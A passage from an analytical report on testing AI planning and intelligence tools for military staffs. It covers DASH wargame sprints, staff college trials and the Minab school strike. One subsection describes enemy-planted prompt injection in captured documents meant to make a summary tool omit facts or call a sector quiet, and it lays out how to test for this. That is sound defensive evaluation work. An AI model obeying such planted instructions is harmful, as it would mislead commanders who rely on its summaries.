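Even with the answer, one exercise would be weak evidence. Claude put the chance of an enemy attack near Tak Fa at about one in three, so an attack there would not be surprising. To find out whether its percentages are reliable, a tester has to compare many of them with what happened. Of all the judgments a tool calls "likely", between 55 and 80% should come true. If 20 out of 40 did, the 95% interval would run from about 35 to 65%, which still overlaps the 55 to 80% range. The 40 judgments would also have to come from separate scenarios.

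A tester could easily turn the exercise into a better test. Claude produced an assessment after every report, so the tester could record the percentages at each step and see when they moved towards the right answer, and whether one misleading report moved them away from it.

### Combining data from several systems

A tool that draws on several databases can make mistakes before it starts writing. The most common is probably misjudging whether two records describe the same thing. Suppose a drone and a patrol see the same tanks in an orchard, but the drone reports six and the patrol reports ten. A tool that fails to match the two reports will warn the commander of sixteen tanks. The opposite error is to match records too readily, which could merge two tank companies into one. Testers can measure both errors by planting pairs of records that they know describe the same thing or different things.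 They need to count the two kinds of error separately, because a change that reduces one tends to increase the other.

Duplicated sources are harder to spot than tanks that have been counted twice. If a villager tells the same story about explosives to a soldier and to a policeman, the brigade will receive two reports by different routes. A tool that then writes "two sources confirm" has counted one source twice. The test packet should contain at least one such pair of reports, with enough detail for a careful reader to recognise that both came from the same source.

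A summary can also get times wrong. Suppose the radio operators use universal time and the brigade uses local time, three hours ahead. The crews then want their fuel at 05:00 local time, and a tool that ignores the difference will lead the brigade to expect movement three hours too early. If a report arrives late, a tool that sorts by time of arrival will treat old news as the latest. The tester should record when somebody observed an event, when somebody wrote it down and when the report arrived, then check which of these times the summary uses.

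Classification, the label that determines who may read a document, affects what belongs in the summary. The intercepted fuel request may be secret while the patrol's report isn't. A summary that includes the request has to carry the higher label, and a version for a partner army without access has to leave it out. The tester can ask for both versions and check that the less restricted one doesn't reveal the request, even in a paraphrase such as "the tanks are expected to refuel overnight". Each audience needs its own coverage list so that the tool doesn't lose marks for correctly withholding information.

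Stale records are the most dangerous of these problems, because a summary of one can pass the claim-by-claim check with full marks.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to the Associated Press report *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children.

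The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013 and, three years later, a fence and a separate entrance for the school. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the Guard's navy still used other buildings on the block.

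At least one US analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets didn't know the building was a school.

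Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did this out of "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

None of this shows an AI error. The campaign used AI to choose targets, and The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. But no public evidence shows that Claude proposed this building or misread anything about it. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases. Albergotti (2026) reached a similar view from his sources in March, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. These accounts rest largely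 on unnamed officials. The military's investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, but in October *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to hold the report back until after the November elections. The full findings could change these conclusions.

A perfectly faithful summary tool could have repeated the mistake. If it had summarised the official record, the checker would have found "naval facility" in the source and marked it as supported.

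A tester can build the same trap with an invented building. The main database lists it as a barracks, based on a seven-year-old image, and carries a warning that the entry is overdue for review. A note in a second database identifies it as a clinic. The tester then varies which databases the agent can search. With both, it should find the note and report the conflict. With only the main one, it can't find the note, but it should give the age of the image, pass on the warning and list the databases it didn't search. The agent should judge the entry's age by when the building was last observed, not by the date on the record, which may only show that a clerk corrected a spelling last week.

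Passing this test wouldn't prevent every such strike. If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite warnings, and they might have done the same if a summary had repeated those warnings.

### False reports and hidden instructions

Some of what an intelligence section reads comes from the enemy, including captured papers, intercepted messages and posts on public websites. An enemy who suspects that an AI tool will read this material can write it to mislead the tool. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centres to run adversarial tests on military models and repeat them with each new version.

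The older danger is a planted report, such as a false message that the tanks have left the orchard. No reader can be sure of recognising a good lie, so the tool shouldn't fail merely for mentioning the message. It should attribute the message, note that it conflicts with the drone and patrol reports, and avoid basing the main judgment on it. ODNI lists possible deception among the factors that analysts should describe when they assess a source. A useful test is to give the tool two packets, one with the planted report and one without, and measure how much the summary's main judgment changes. The tester can then add a second and a third false report with the same origin. If the summary becomes more certain each time, the tool is counting reports without checking whether they share an origin.

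A newer danger is prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions to the AI tool, perhaps in a place where an officer wouldn't look. They might tell it to ignore certain reports or describe a sector as quiet. A language model receives both its orders and its source material as text, and can mistake one for the other. The tool should treat the planted instructions as part of the document's contents, keep them from affecting the summary and alert the officer, because text planted by an enemy reveals something about his intentions.

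Testers can begin with a harmless instruction, such as one to include a particular odd word, since anyone can see whether the tool followed it. It is harder to tell whether the tool followed an instruction to leave a fact out. The tester has to run the packet several times with the instruction and several times without it, and compare how often the fact appears. If the 40-tonne limit appears in nine out of ten drafts without the hidden text and in two out of ten with it, the tool is following the instruction. An agent's log matters as much as its draft, because an instruction might also lead the agent to open a file or send a message unrelated to the summary.

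Passing a test for hidden instructions is weaker evidence than passing a test for ordinary errors. If a tool ignores the hidden text in 60 unrelated packets, the usual calculation gives an upper bound of about 5% on its failure rate. But that bound applies only to instructions like those the tester wrote, and an enemy won't choose wording at random and can keep trying until something works. People who didn't help build the tool should therefore write some of the attacks, and the tool's permissions should limit the damage when one succeeds.

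## Running a short evaluation sprint

Writing realistic packets, rubrics and stand-in databases can take months, and a headquarters may want to know much sooner whether a tool is worth that effort. An evaluation sprint is a trial of days or weeks in which developers and military users build, test and adjust a tool together. The best-documented series is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. Its users are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Although they decide in minutes and a headquarters may plan for days, both need to generate and compare options.

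### Ten working days

A sprint needs a narrow task because nobody can build and test a whole planning system in two weeks. The Air Force takes its tasks from a model that divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each of the first three DASH rounds tested one of those 13 decisions.

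DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes a procedure in which battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home stations. This gives the Air Force a baseline and lets the developers see where the crews struggle. The developers then write software for two weeks and try it repeatedly in similar scenarios. The host unit, the 805th Combat Training Squadron, then analyses the results.

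According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, trial runs in the second round lasted 45 minutes, and developers often sat next to the battle managers. An officer could point out a bad option and see whether the next version avoided it. Some developers ran through the simulation themselves while airmen coached them.

This closeness helps while the developers are building the tool, but it gets in the way of scoring. A developer in the next chair can explain a confusing screen, which won't happen in a real headquarters. If the brigade with the two bridges wanted to try a tool that proposes river crossings, it could divide the time like this:

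| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Officers solve several crossing problems without the tool while developers watch |
| 2–7 | Developers change the tool daily, and officers try each version in short runs |
| 8 | Developers fix the last faults and freeze the software |
| 9–10 | Officers solve new problems with and without the tool while developers stay out of the room |

The scored problems must be new because developers who spend a week on a problem about one flooded river may build a tool that works only on that problem.

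The order of the runs matters too. In DASH 1, the crews worked without the tools first and then used them on similar but not identical scenarios. Changing the scenario prevents crews from repeating remembered answers, but they still have more practice by the second run, and the second scenario may be easier. A better design splits the officers into two groups. The first solves problem A without the tool and then problem B with it, while the second solves A with the tool and then B without it. This keeps practice or an easier problem from favouring the tool.

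### The first rounds

In September 2024, the U.S. Air Force ran a five-day sprint on generating courses of action. The Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes how eight companies and a military team refined their software for three days before battle managers and other operators examined it for two. The organisers considered speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said the results "certainly exceeded human ability", but that the team didn't yet have good enough data for final conclusions.

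In DASH 1, in April 2025, four companies and a military coding team built tools to help US and Canadian battle managers decide which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something a crew had detected. In Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), an official account, Cannon reports that crews with the tools cut their average decision time "seven-fold". The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

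The time saving in these results is for crews using the tools, while the other figures are for the software itself. The software's error rate doesn't measure how many bad options the crews accepted, and a crew can save time by checking less.

DASH 2 followed in July, when six companies and a military team built software to choose the best available weapons for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with similar accuracy. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

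At another company, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. About two thirds of that tool's errors must therefore have had one cause, and a sprint is good at finding faults of that kind. The 90% is a projection, however. A fix can cause new errors, so the developers would have to run the corrected version on new problems to confirm the improvement.

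The published speed figures for DASH 2 vary widely. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Another official gave figures of ten options in about eight seconds against three in about 16 minutes, which is about 120 times faster per set of options, or 400 times faster per option. The measurements probably started or ended at different points. The useful measure for a staff is the time from when the problem arrives to when an officer has checked and approved an option.

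### General Claude's reservations

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force, who gave the eight-second figure, was more cautious than the press releases. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and expects that people will need to check them for the foreseeable future. He describes the errors as subtle and says two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. Days earlier, Col. Jonathan Zall, another officer on the programme, had said in the official release that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

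Both accounts can be accurate, because software with the same error rate as the officers will produce more bad options if it produces more options. If 70% of options are valid, a set of three contains about one bad option and a set of 300 contains about 90. An officer reviewing all 300 in the 16 minutes that a human crew needed would have about three seconds for each. The DASH 2 tools ranked their options, which helps. But the share of valid options among the top few then matters more than the overall share, and the Air Force's accounts give no figure for the top few.

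The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* includes an example from General Claude in which the software picks a weapon with an infrared sensor but doesn't allow for cloud. Although the headline refers to hallucinations, this error is an omission, because the tool hasn't invented anything.

The organisers were partly responsible for errors of this kind. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, then commander of the 805th, told DefenseScoop that some decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force hadn't supplied weather variables, which a human would consider automatically. Developers can't fix that by improving the algorithm alone, but the tool could at least warn the officer that it has no weather data. When graders find an omission, they should record whether the missing fact was in the material the tool received.

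### Which tools used generative AI?

Some of the DASH tools used generative models, but the public accounts don't link any of the official scores to a particular kind of software. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the DASH 1 tools as "agentic AI". In Osborn's *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (2026), Ohlund mentions agentic workflows and large language models when discussing the 2025 rounds, and a colleague adds that the work also involved plenty of ordinary programming.

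One company, the software firm Raft, has identified itself as a participant. Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force* repeats Raft's announcement that it demonstrated AI agents and language models at a DASH event. This was probably DASH 1, because Raft uses that round's term for a recommendation, "BattleEffects". Raft claims that its system recognised hostile formations and reacted to them within two seconds 99% of the time. That task is much narrower than drafting a plan.

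The companies in DASH 2 and DASH 3 remain anonymous. Their best tools could have been language models, conventional programs that search through permitted combinations of aircraft and weapons, or a mixture. The tools' speed doesn't show which they were, since many copies of a language model can run at once. A headquarters that wants a language model to write its operation orders therefore can't assume that a good DASH score applies to that model.

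### 97% against 48%

DASH 3 produced the most widely quoted comparison. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* dates it to December 2025, but official photographs show it under way in September. Six companies and a military team built tools to generate battle courses of action, which are sequences of actions, including those of supporting forces such as refuelling aircraft. The crews came from the US, Canada and the UK.

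According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90% faster, and the "best in machine-class" solutions reached 97%.

In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training and put them under stress. The crews had an hour to solve problems across several military domains, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews also worked without their usual networks and performance data, which are classified.

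Crews and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of weapon statistics. The crews often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best tools retained everything. This is a real advantage, since staffs do face unfamiliar problems under pressure. But the 48% is weak evidence of how well a trained crew would do with familiar data and time to look things up.

The best tool's developers had also normalised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative parts of the briefing into a form the software could use. The published times don't appear to include that work. If a headquarters receives a new packet every day, someone may have to repeat the preparation each time. A fairer trial would give the crews the same cleaned-up tables or add the preparation time to the tool's total.

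It isn't clear who decided which options were viable. Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation only to "the Air Force", and Henley doesn't name the judges. Neither account gives the judges' criteria, the number of options they judged, or whether they knew which options came from a machine. The 805th helps to run the sprints, enters its own coding team and analyses the results, so its staff have some interest in a good outcome. An easy safeguard would be to have officers from another unit mark the options without knowing who wrote them.

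Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3 also needs care. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, and the best tool's non-viable options would probably count under that definition. Ohlund may have meant something narrower, such as inventing an aircraft that doesn't exist. A tool can avoid such inventions and still propose a plan that fails.

The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. This means the 97% also doesn't show that developers had solved the weather problem from DASH 2.

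### Best tools and average crews

The DASH 3 comparison sets the best machine result against typical human performance. In this invented sprint, six tools and four crews solve the same problems, and judges record the share of valid options:

| | Best result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Six tools | 97% | 67% |
| Four crews | 70% | 48% |

In this example, the best tool beats the average crew by 49 percentage points, the average tool beats the average crew by 19, and the best tool beats the best crew by 27. The gap between the averages in the real DASH 3 could have been larger or smaller. If the other five companies' tools had averaged 38%, all six would have averaged about 48%, the same as the crews.

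A headquarters that will buy only one tool cares most about the best tool's score, but anyone claiming that AI generally outperforms human planners needs the average across all the tools. Finney told DefenseScoop that the sprints were meant to show that the process was better, not that one vendor was better than another. For that purpose, the average would be more informative than the winner's score.

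Picking the best result also rewards luck. Suppose six equally good tools each answer 30 unrelated problems, and each tool is right 80% of the time. The highest score will average about 89%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 97% and 48% unless the judges assessed very few problems. Even so, the evaluators should test the winner on a fresh set of problems and report that second score.

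### The rounds held in 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force held a larger version called MASH, where the M stands for "Multi-Decision". It joined the three functions from the earlier rounds, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). One tool recommended actions, a second matched forces to them, and a third built courses of action. Software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between tools from different companies.

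Joining tools together is closer to how a planning agent works, but it lets early errors spread. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time. A sprint that joins tools together should therefore score each tool as well as the final option, so that evaluators can tell which tool to fix.

Airmen and Space Force personnel were the expert evaluators in MASH, and the developers sat directly behind them. Capt. Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that it could now complete five or six with the tool. But the team had also had another week of practice by then. In July, Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way, but that early trends resembled those of previous rounds.

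Another DASH round took place that month, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The teams again built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. The rules of engagement changed partway through the scenarios. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured the baseline runs and those with the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to crews and developers. Fast feedback is useful while developers are still changing the tool, but it also encourages them to improve whatever the display measures. If it counts options, they may just make the tool generate more. Developers shouldn't see the results of the final scored run until it is over.

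Neither of Henley's 2026 accounts of MASH and the July round gives a figure for the share of valid options, so the DASH 3 scores seem to be the latest the Air Force has published.

### What two weeks can settle

A sprint can show whether officers understand the tool's screens, whether the tool can read the data formats it will be given, and whether it has obvious faults. A fault that affects one problem in five will almost certainly appear at least once in 20 unrelated problems, but a sample that small is poor evidence about rare errors.

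Two weeks is also too short to show how a tool performs over months, as its data and models change and officers get used to trusting it. A sprint on one decision can't test a whole plan either, because parts that look sound separately may not fit together, such as a fuel plan that doesn't match the timetable. Testing a whole plan takes a trial with a full staff. Even after DASH 3, Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was only one of the 13 steps towards an executable plan.

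A team can reasonably use a sprint to decide whether to stop, change the tool or pay for a longer trial, but a good sprint alone isn't sufficient evidence for fielding a tool that drafts operation orders. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, then the 805th's director of operations, distinguished the DASH rounds from tests, which he said people enter "expecting to pass". There may be pressure to field a tool after a sprint anyway. GovCIO's *Air Force Pushes 'AI-First' Strategy* quotes the Air Force's goal of "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist".

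Each sprint should leave enough of a record for an outsider to recalculate its main results. At a minimum, it should include:

- the task, the claim and the pass marks, as the organisers wrote them before the first day
- the scored problems and the data that each tool and crew received
- each tool's type and version, any model it used, and the hours people spent preparing its data
- the crews' experience, the order of their runs and any help from developers
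- the results of every tool and crew, as counts of problems and options as well as percentages
- the judges' names or roles, their criteria, their disagreements and whether they knew who had written each option
- the times at which the clock started and stopped, including the time officers spent checking
- every serious error, its probable cause, and whether anyone tested the correction on new problems

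A published version can keep the companies anonymous with labels such as Tool A and Tool B. Readers could then see every tool's scores, including the low ones.

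## Comparing staffs with and without AI in colleges and exercises

Finding out whether an AI tool improves a whole plan requires comparing similar staffs as they plan the same operation with and without it. Staff colleges are a convenient place to do this because their students plan invented campaigns every year, and those plans are never carried out. The published comparisons are few and small, and most leave out something that could change the result, such as the time officers spent correcting the tool's drafts.

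### Two students against fourteen

The most direct comparison comes from the US Army's Command and General Staff College. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor there, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describes two groups that did mission analysis on the same scenario. Fourteen students used the standard manual method with minimal AI help, and two others built AI agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform.

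The pair divided the work among four agents. The first read the order, the annexes and the doctrine manuals, then listed tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. The second saw only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant manuals, and described the terrain and the enemy. The third combined their findings into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. The fourth turned all this into slides without access to the original documents, so it could not catch an earlier agent's mistake.

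The fourteen students took about five hours, while the pair spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products. Weist and Kepley report that the AI brief was 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on graphics. The intelligence section was only 30% equivalent because the agents could describe a map overlay but not draw one. The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'. The AI brief lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the instructions. But listing risks was one of the first agent's duties, so a later agent may have dropped them.

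The human staff's five hours and the pair's two are hard to compare. In labour, the gap is much wider, at about 70 student-hours against four. But a class has fourteen students because fourteen people need to learn the job, and a smaller group might have finished just as fast. The parts of the human staff's time add up to 5.5 hours, including half an hour of rehearsal, while the parts listed for the pair include neither rehearsal nor checking. To brief a real commander, the pair would also have had to draw the maps, write the risk assessments and compare the text with the order, and the article gives no time for that work.

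The trial also changed both team size and tools at the same time. Testing a pair of students without agents, or fourteen students with agents, would have helped separate the two effects.

Equivalence is an odd measure of quality because it treats the human brief as the right answer. It doesn't credit an AI brief for including a task that all fourteen students missed, or penalize it for omitting a load limit that they also omitted. Weist and Kepley don't describe independent graders, written criteria or any attempt to hide which team wrote which brief. The agents also ran on the equivalent of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, so the 60% figure is a poor guide to what a current model would draft.

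*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Weist, Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a larger exercise at the college. For two weeks, 61 students acted as a division's staff, while a single medical service officer with little targeting experience ran the corps headquarters above them with the help of an AI tool. With the tool, the officer could send the students daily updates on three divisions, reports of damage to the enemy and new problems to solve. When the organisers had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the tool produced two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units.

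This looks like a useful training aid, but no group did the exercise without it. Much of the evidence of improvement is that the summaries got longer. Intelligence and executive summaries rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but averaged 20 with the tool. A division staff with 20 pages to read may be worse off, and Weist himself warns of products that are long but shallow. By the third day, after the organisers had fed its summaries back into it, the tool was projecting the enemy's movements five days ahead. Weist gives no figures for the accuracy of these projections. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because the tool also wrote the reports of the enemy's actions.

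### A spoken plan at Fort Polk

Field exercises add fatigue, a deadline and an opposing force. The best account of AI in one comes from three officers of the 3rd Mobile Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their brigade used AI at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana.

Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive plan for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and artillery officers added details. A tool transcribed the discussion, and thirty minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operation order in the correct format. The staff produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours, which the officers consider much faster than most brigades manage there.

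The brigade's commander, Col. Ryan Bell, sounds less enthusiastic in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*. Speaking about a rotation in April 2026, he says language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", so they are not good for developing courses of action. He found that AI could help test a course of action and that it sped up orders. The brigade could send its battalions a warning order, a short early notice that lets them start preparing, less than half an hour after the division's order arrived, though his officers say within an hour.

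These two accounts describe one brigade, and almost certainly one rotation, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. Both can be right because choosing a course of action and writing it up as an order are different steps. At Fort Polk, the officers had built the concept by hand before the tool wrote anything, and the transcript already contained the routes, objectives and timings. If that order took the usual 23 hours, the staff spent about twelve of them on work before the talk and another ten or so after the first draft, so drafting in half an hour sped up only a small part of the job.

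Bell and his officers give different reasons for keeping AI away from courses of action. Bell blames the technology, so better models or map-based tools might remove his objection. His officers think that deciding where to fight and what to risk belongs to the commander and staff, however good the models become. The U.S. Army's research laboratory is more hopeful, saying that its map-based tool, COA-GPT, could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The brigade's experience can't settle the question because the staff didn't ask AI for courses of action during the rotation, so it had no AI-drafted ones to compare with its own.

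Testing a plan suited the tools better. The executive officer had an AI tool write difficult questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Such questions can expose a fault that everybody had missed, and a weak one takes only a minute to discuss.

The three officers report that the drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order, invented control measures and march times that were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat a draft as checked. But the officers don't say how many errors there were, and the errors caught don't show how many got through. Measuring that would require seeding the drafts with known errors in advance.

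According to Bell, battalions were ready 72 hours early in a defensive battle, and their defence held against three chemical attacks. AI may well have given them that time, but a year of preparation with the tools, a capable staff or an opponent's poor decision may have done so too. Neither account gives figures for the same brigade without AI, or for another brigade facing the same attack. The network was also unclassified and working, and the officers warn that a wartime network may be neither.

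### Machine plans and 17 human teams

Researchers can get more human-written plans by using an exercise in which many teams receive the same order. At NATO's Locked Shields 2025, 17 teams defended an invented country's military systems and infrastructure against cyber-attacks. Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026) gave the same task to AI agents in *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*.

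Sarjakivi and Moilanen built five versions of an agent. The simplest had only a short instruction, and later versions added better instructions, a searchable document store and hand-picked background material. The last could also revise its plan after a separate tool had wargamed it. They ran each version three times on each of three models and kept the most complete and coherent of each model's three plans. Three professionals with experience of leading national teams scored the resulting 15 plans.

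The best version had the hand-picked background but no wargaming, and its plan scored seven out of ten. With GPT-5, this version got full marks for choosing what to defend. Wargaming made the plan worse because the agent focused on technical details, some of them invented, and lost part of its list of things to defend. A planning team that adds a checking tool should therefore test whether it improves the final plan.

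The agents also proposed teams that were on average 85% smaller than the real ones. This is probably a mistake, but the average real team isn't the right size either, since the high-performing teams had 23% fewer people than average. In a hypothetical case where the average team had 200 members, the high-performing teams would have had about 154 and the agents would have proposed 30.

The comparison with humans is weaker than the number of teams suggests. Sarjakivi and Moilanen didn't have the teams' plans and had to infer the main decisions from reports the teams wrote after the exercise. The experts scored only the machine-made plans, so nobody knows what score a good human plan would have received.

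Keeping the best of three runs also makes the agents look better than they are. If a tool writes a good plan one time in three, the best of three independent runs will be good about 70% of the time, but an officer has to read all three to find it. Sarjakivi and Moilanen conclude that agents can significantly speed up planning, but they report no planning times for the agents or the teams. Their results are stronger evidence that background material matters and that agents need help with staffing than that using agents saves time.

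### Staff designs that no staff tried

A tool's value may depend on how a headquarters organises itself around it. Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report for the Washington research centre CSIS, compared three designs for a staff that works with agents:

- In the Networked Staff, each existing section, such as intelligence or supply, has its own agent, and officers review what it produces.
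- In the Relational Staff, several groups of agents each write a complete plan, and the commander chooses between them.
- In the Adaptive Staff, officers and agents keep revising a plan together as conditions change.

The comparison used three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rated written descriptions of each design against each campaign, giving 90 scores per design. Experienced officers helped develop and criticise the ideas in three workshops, but no human staff planned an operation under any of the designs.

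| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write in their key findings that the Adaptive Staff scored highest across all models and scenarios, but their appendix shows that the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), a public summary of the work, repeats the mistake by saying that the Adaptive design did better "in each case". The appendix also gives the Adaptive Staff an overall average of 4.39, but if each campaign contributed the same number of scores, the three campaign averages in the table would give 4.23. The Adaptive Staff would still lead overall, but by a smaller margin.

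The statistical tests in the appendix make the result look stronger than it is, because repeated scores from three models are far from 90 independent judgements. The models might also all score designs higher for words such as "adaptive" and "feedback". Renaming the designs and scoring them again would be a simple way to check this.

Another key finding is that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster", but the appendix gives only scores, not the number of options or the time taken. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells agents to headquarters. The report is most useful as a list of designs to try, and Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend years of wargames to test those designs against one another.

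### Where the 36% comes from

Scale AI claims that teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, which is the most precise claim about staff work in circulation. *Media Monitor* adds that the quality of their output was "equal to or higher than control groups". The mention of control groups suggests that someone ran a proper comparison.

The study behind the claim has no public name, and its design is unpublished. *Media Monitor* does not name the research organisation, and Scale AI's advertisement for the eBook does not mention a study. The staff college trial is an unlikely source, because its agents ran on Palantir's platform and its saving was 60%. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), a paper aimed at European governments, describes agents as "already proven" in American pilot systems but leaves operational evidence to later papers.

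The figure could still be right, but a reader cannot tell how many teams took part, who chose them, what they planned, whether the measured time included checking, or who judged the quality. "Equal" quality is particularly hard to prove, because with only four teams the organisers may see no difference in grades even if one exists. To support the claim, they would have to decide beforehand how much worse a brief could be and still count as equal, then test enough teams to rule out a larger drop.

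Even if the figure is right for mission analysis, total planning time falls by a much smaller percentage. If mission analysis takes five hours out of twenty, cutting that time by 36% saves 1.8 hours, or 9% of the total.

### A fairer trial

A staff college could run a much better comparison with its current students. For the brigade with the two bridges, it might form fourteen staffs of four officers and write two planning packets of similar difficulty. Each staff would solve one packet with the tool and the other without it, as in the swapped design for a sprint.

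The organisers should assign officers and packets by lot. They first sort the officers by planning experience and draw lots within each level to form the staffs, so that no staff gets all the veterans. They then draw again to decide which packet each staff solves with the tool and which it solves first. If officers choose for themselves, those who enjoy working with AI will tend to join the AI side, and the trial will partly measure their enthusiasm. All officers need the same amount of practice with the tool beforehand, and each staff should have four members in both halves of the trial.

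Both packets should have the same number of pages, tasks and traps. If a 40-tonne bridge limit is hidden in an annex of one, the other might have a hidden detail about a tunnel too low for fuel trucks. A few staffs outside the trial should try both packets first, because packets of the same length can still differ in difficulty. If an AI tool plays the division headquarters, the organisers should write and freeze its messages in advance. Otherwise, two staffs could receive different information and plan for different situations.

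Graders shouldn't know which briefs came from a staff with the tool. An assistant can put every brief into the same template and remove file names and other clues without changing the content. All staffs should have the same page limit and use the same map symbols, because those without the tool may draw better maps and those with it may write longer paragraphs. After grading, graders can guess which briefs involved AI. If they are right far more than half the time, the organisers should report that graders could tell the briefs apart.

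At least two officers from another unit should grade each brief against the packet and a list of requirements fixed in advance. Comparing the AI-aided brief only with a human one can hide a gap that both share. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe an Army War College exercise on a Chinese cyber-attack in which students left Taiwan out of their proposals. Neither the scenario nor the AI tool had mentioned it, so a grader who compared the students' work with the tool's would not have noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about problems without precedent, but one exercise with GPT-4o, now an old model, is far too little evidence for that.

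One staff with the tool and one without are too few, because the staff with the tool will finish first about half the time even if the tool makes no difference. With three of each, there are 20 possible combinations of staffs for the three fastest places, so the three with the tool will take all of them by luck one time in 20.

Detecting a smaller time saving takes more staffs. Suppose that unaided staffs take six hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour saving, the trial would need about 24 staffs on each side. If every staff works both with and without the tool, and the two times are moderately correlated, 14 staffs in all would be enough. A large staff college could run a trial of that size, though a brigade preparing to deploy could not. The trial would be large enough to test for the time saving, but 14 briefs produced with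 the tool are far too few to show how often critical errors occur.

### Three hours saved, one hour kept

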